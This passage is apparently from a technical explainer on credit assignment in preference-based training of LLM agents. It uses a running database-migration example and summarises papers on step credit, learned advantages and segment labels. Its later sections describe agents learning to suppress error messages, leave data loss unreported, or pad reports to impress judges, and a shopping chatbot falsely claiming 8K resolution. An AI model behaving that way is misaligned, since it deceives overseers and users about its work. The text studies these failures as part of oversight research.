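Suppose the restore procedure passes its checks, and an engineer who has seen both databases labels run A better than run B. The developer then trains the agent on that label. The label contains at most one bit of information, but training on it changes the probability of all 28 steps in the two runs after the fork.

### One label on 28 steps

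The simplest method gives every action in a run the same credit, which is the number that sets how far training raises or lowers an action's probability. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO does this when it scores whole runs. Suppose every action in run A gets a credit of +1 and every action in run B gets −1. If two of run A's steps needlessly repeated a check, and seven of run B's eight steps were sound repairs, training would make the needless checks more likely and the sound repairs less likely.

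| Steps | Quality | Credit from the label |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps before the fork | Same in both runs | +1 and −1, which cancel |
| Run A: 18 steps | Useful | +1 each |
| Run A: two repeated checks | Wasted | +1 each |
| Run B: seven repairs | Sound | −1 each |
| Run B: dropping the column | Harmful | −1 |

Nine of the 28 steps after the fork get credit with the wrong sign. If the developer divides each run's credit by its length, the credit for the shared steps no longer cancels either. Counting the prefix, run A has 30 steps and run B has 18, so each shared step gets 1/30 − 1/18, or about −0.02. Training would then make the agent slightly less likely to create a backup, although both runs did.

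Averaging over many labels corrects some of these errors. If runs that contain a certain step win 55% of their comparisons, that step's average credit is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. Each label gives a credit of +1 or −1, so about 400 labels are needed to put the average two standard errors above zero. But more labels don't help if good and bad steps always occur together. An agent that usually drops old columns after patching the database will learn to avoid patching, unless some runs patch it and keep the column.

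*BLPO* (2026) reports a case from WebShop in which an agent chose the blanket size the user had asked for, but the run failed. The step got negative credit when the method used only that task, and positive credit when it also included similar steps in other tasks, such as choosing a requested shirt size. In successful runs, redundant steps can get positive credit. *TrajEvolve* (2026) notes that existing methods struggle to find these steps, and it instead classifies each step as necessary or unnecessary.

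### Mistaking regret for reward

A developer can also train a reward model to score every step, fitting it so that the run the judges preferred usually has the higher total. This assumes that judges compare runs by partial return. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a model learns if the judges actually compare runs by regret.

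The model learns each action's *advantage*, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is the negative of regret. The best action in a state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative one. At the shop's fork, restoring has an advantage of −10 and patching −4. The developer then passes these numbers to a reinforcement learning program that uses them as rewards and maximises their sum.

Using learned advantages as rewards is harmless if the best action in every state scores exactly 0. The highest possible total from any state is then also 0, and the agent reaches it by always taking the best action. The agent may even learn faster than it would from the true rewards, because each score already includes the action's later consequences. This happened in Knox and colleagues' simulations.

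Partial return has the same problem with segments of equal length. Adding a constant to every step's score changes no label but can change which behaviour is best. For example, an agent might still have ten necessary steps to take, the last of which ends the task.

| Action | Correct advantage | Scores 2 too high | Scores 2 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A necessary step | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| A needless check | −1 | +1 | −3 |
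| Stopping now | −5 | −3 | −7 |

With the correct scores, the agent totals 0 if it finishes the work and −5 if it stops now, so it finishes. If the scores are too high, it can earn 1 point for every needless check and never has a reason to stop. If they are too low, finishing totals −20, so it stops at once.

Knox and colleagues compared treating learned advantages as rewards with using them correctly, in 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 training runs. In 73 of those 75, the researchers could predict which method did better from whether the agent could gain by going in circles and whether the best behaviour was to stop.

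Using the advantages correctly means taking the highest-scoring action in each state, without adding up future scores. Adding a constant to every score then doesn't change which action is chosen. According to Knox and colleagues, chat training already works this way because it treats each reply as a separate decision. But if a developer sums the scores from a reward model trained that way over a 200-step run, the constant can affect the result.

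A partial remedy is to add zero-reward steps after the end of a run, so that the data show what stopping is worth. This moved the best scores closer to 0, but they did not reach it. In a related test, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added pairs in which one clip ended earlier than the other, and the learned behaviour beat random movement significantly more often. Knox and colleagues warn that even with the added steps, training often produces an arbitrary bias towards or against stopping.

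### Short segments and the current agent's future

*SP3O* assumes that judges compare segments by a form of bootstrapped return, which values the end of a segment by what the current agent would achieve from there. Training then uses these preferences directly, without a reward model. All the steps in a segment still share one label, but a segment might have 20 steps where a whole run has 1,000.

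If a judge reads a fixed number of steps, longer segments mean fewer labels, so the error due to chance grows with the square root of segment length. But longer segments also reduce the effect of the judge's mistakes about the future, because each step further away is discounted. With a discount of 1% per step, going from 5-step to 50-step segments roughly triples the chance error and reduces the weight of the judge's mistakes from 96% to 61%. In a test with a simulated running robot, the best length increased with the number of steps the judge could read, as this trade-off predicts.

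On three simulated robots, *SP3O* compared its segment-based method with methods that label whole runs, showing the judge the same number of steps for each. On the longest runs, the segment-based method did best on all three robots with at least one of its segment lengths. It was also used to train a language model to write less toxic text by comparing single sentences, where it beat one competitor and matched the other. When the texts grew from 64 to 256 tokens, it learned faster while both competitors slowed down.

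The judges were programs, though. For the robots, the simulated judge used the rewards that actually followed each segment, which a person wouldn't know, and gave 50 answers per pair. With 1,000-step runs and 50-step segments, that comes to about 4.5 million answers over all of training, more than any labelling project could buy from people.

### Labels on whole conversations

Longer comparisons are sometimes better. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that asks the user for details instead of answering. A judge who sees only that turn can't tell whether the question was useful, because that depends on the user's reply and what the chatbot does with it.

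In one experiment, a simulated teacher learned to explain a topic to a simulated student in conversations of about ten turns. One version learned from preferences between whole conversations. To divide credit among the turns, a second network predicted from the conversation so far how the final comparison would go, and a turn earned credit if it improved on that prediction. Other versions learned from preferences between two replies at the same turn. In some of these, a judge rated the replies by their likely effect on the conversation, and in others, the program continued the conversation from each reply and the judge compared the endings.

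With the usual kind of reward model, training on whole conversations beat training on the judge's ratings of single replies in 55% of comparisons for a model with 770 million parameters and 82% for one with 3 billion. For the smaller model, it also beat training on labels made by continuing both replies, in 59% of comparisons by a different judge. A variant that predicted preferences directly, without giving each conversation a score, did better still. It doesn't need judges' preferences to fit on one scale, so it could represent cycles like the one among runs A, B and D.

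This result is compatible with the gains from branching. Shani and colleagues suggest that labels on continuations go out of date as the model changes, but Tree-GRPO draws new continuations throughout training. The result is good evidence that judging a turn before its consequences are known can mislead training. It is weaker evidence about 200-step agent runs, because language models supplied all the labels and the ten-turn lessons had no hidden database.

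### Passing a ranking down to the steps

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaFlow*, keep the knockout tournament of *ArenaRL* but ask the judge for more. In each match, the judge also names the steps that contributed most to the winner's success. A run's place in the ranking gives it a credit A, and each step k then gets

credit of step k = A + max(A, 0) × g(k)

g(k) is 0 for steps that no judge named and up to 1 for the others. Steps named in later rounds count more because the run was beating stronger opponents by that point. If the shop's run A has a credit of +1, restoring the backup might get +2 and a repeated check +1. If run B has a credit of −1, the max(A, 0) term is zero, so all its steps get −1. The method therefore gives extra credit to the best steps of good runs, but it still rewards wasted steps in those runs and penalises sound repairs in bad ones.

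The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter travel-planning agent beat a set of reference runs after training, excluding ties.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| *ArenaRL* | 35.9% |
| *ArenaFlow* without its memory of useful strategies | 41.2% |
| *ArenaFlow* without step credit | 48.6% |
| *ArenaFlow* with equal weight for every round | 51.1% |
| *ArenaFlow* | 55.4% |

Step credit adds 6.8 points, 4.3 of which depend on giving later rounds more weight. The memory, which stores strategies from winning runs and puts them in the agent's instructions, adds 14.2 points. Much of the advantage over *ArenaRL* therefore comes from the memory rather than from step credit. The advantage may also be smaller than it looks. *ArenaRL* itself reports 41.8% with groups of the same size, probably because its agent was first trained on example runs. As with *ArenaRL*, one of the two final judges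 had also supplied the training labels.

The additional output takes little extra computation, raising language model calls from 240 to 248 and tokens by about 30%. When three human experts labelled the decisive steps in 200 comparisons, 82% of the steps the judge identified matched their majority view, and the judge identified 77% of the steps the majority chose. This agreement is much higher than the students' agreement on failures in *LongRCA Bench*, though identifying which steps helped a winner is a different task from finding where a run went wrong.

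*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines coarse whole-run credit with noisier comparisons of single steps. Its method had the highest average success rates of those compared on ALFWorld and WebShop. The method sets the mix for each step by how improbable the agent's text was. Fu and colleagues found that this improbability barely predicts whether sibling runs end differently, so the gain may come mostly from mixing the two kinds of credit.

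### Runs that look better than they are

Better credit assignment can't correct a label that is wrong because the judge missed something. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied judges who see only part of what happened. In their example, an agent installs software and the judge reads a log. The agent can suppress error messages when it runs a command. If the judge trusts a clean log too much, training teaches the agent to hide its errors.

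They assume that a judge scores each run by its expected value given what the judge can see. For any run,

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

With unlimited labels, ordinary training finds the behaviour with the highest apparent value. If that behaviour is not truly the best, the judge must either overestimate it more or underestimate it less than it does the best one. Lang and colleagues call the first case *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up some real value to make a good impression. Their proof requires that the same events always produce the same record.

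Both can occur in the shop. Suppose a judge reads only the record and suspects that 10% of silent patches with passing tests and 25% of unfinished migrations with a short record hide a loss. A patch without a loss is worth 85, and any migration with a loss is worth 30.

| Run | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Patched, loss reported | 30 | 30 |
| Patched, loss not mentioned | 30 | 79.5 |
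| Restored, short record | 80 | 67.5 |
| Restored, five more steps spent on reporting | 75 | 75 |

Training on these judgements makes the agent less likely to report a loss and more likely to write long reports after restoring, whether or not it intends to.

Divergence makes the problem worse because the two records may differ in how much information they contain. If two patched runs leave equally short records and only one lost the notes, the judge sees no difference, so the label is random and such errors average out over many pairs. But when a silent patch is compared with a well-documented restoration, the judge prefers the patch (79.5 against 75) and will repeat this mistake in similar pairs. The judge would prefer the restoration only if they suspected that more than 18% of silent patches involved a loss. Lang and colleagues calculated similar thresholds for their examples, and the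 trained agents changed their behaviour almost exactly where predicted.

More labels don't remove this kind of error. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) proves a similar result for a learning program that has to infer hidden states. More comparisons shrink one part of its error bound, but not the part due to wrong inferences about those states.

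### Showing the judge more

If the developer knows what the judge saw and believed, training can account for it. Lang and colleagues tried this on four toy cases in which ordinary training had failed. It found the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those to luck. This method can't remove all uncertainty. If a successful installation leaves the same record whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, the developer can't learn from any set of labels how much the judge would mind the suppression. A real developer also has to guess the judge's beliefs, which vary from person to person.

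A simpler precaution is to train the reward model only on what the judge saw. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that this prevents a mismatch between what the judge saw and what the reward model sees. If the judge saw only run B's closing message but the reward model reads the full log, the reward model may learn that dropping columns is good. But a reward model that sees only the closing message can't detect the dropped columns either.

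In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings from a language model playing the customer. When the customer rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of the purchases fell until it was negative. One chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the customer saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the advice, both satisfaction and real value rose. A study with human participants also favoured this method.

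The simulation must not depend on the agent's own claims. For the shop, the developer could simulate a morning of orders starting from each database and show the judge the results. This takes extra compute for every pair, and it would reveal the loss in run B only if someone in the simulation needed the old order notes.

### What better labels cost

Labeling two criteria separately doubles the number of questions, and the labels alone don't show which steps deserve credit. In the shop's pair, A wins on safety and B on completeness, so with equal weights the two credits cancel and the agent learns nothing. The labels become useful when the developer applies each one to the relevant steps. If three of run B's eight steps changed or deleted columns, the safety penalty could fall on those three, and the completeness credit on the steps that converted tables. *TRCA* (2026) similarly adds signals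 from a rubric to each action's share of the whole-run credit. Somebody has to write the rubric and decide which steps it covers.

Confidence weights give clear judgements more influence. For the robots, *SP3O* weights each pair by the logarithm of the odds among its 50 answers, so a 45-to-5 split counts 2.2 and a 30-to-20 split only 0.4. *ArenaFlow* tests confidence weights directly with an equal-weight version, but its weights apply to named steps rather than whole pairs. Weighting pairs by agreement requires several judges per pair, and using three people triples the reading time. It also gives full weight to a mistake that all the judges share, such as overlooking the same missing column.

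Discarding unclear pairs is simpler, but it wastes the time spent judging them. If 40% of pairs are unclear, the developer has to collect 1.67 times as many to end up with the same number of usable pairs. For its text experiment, *SP3O* dropped pairs whose toxicity scores differed by less than 0.05, without testing whether this helped. Robot experiments by Mu and colleagues showed that keeping only the clearest pairs can reduce success. Discarding also doesn't protect against hidden losses, because a run that finishes a migration and passes its tests can look like a clear winner despite them.

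Lang and colleagues also mention the option of combining many cheap labels based on partial records with a few expensive ones based on full access. Suppose the shop has 500 labelled pairs and an engineer inspects both databases in a random 50. If five labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The engineer should also note which run left the shorter record in each of those five pairs. If it was the preferred run every time, the developer should add the column search to every record and collect new labels before training.
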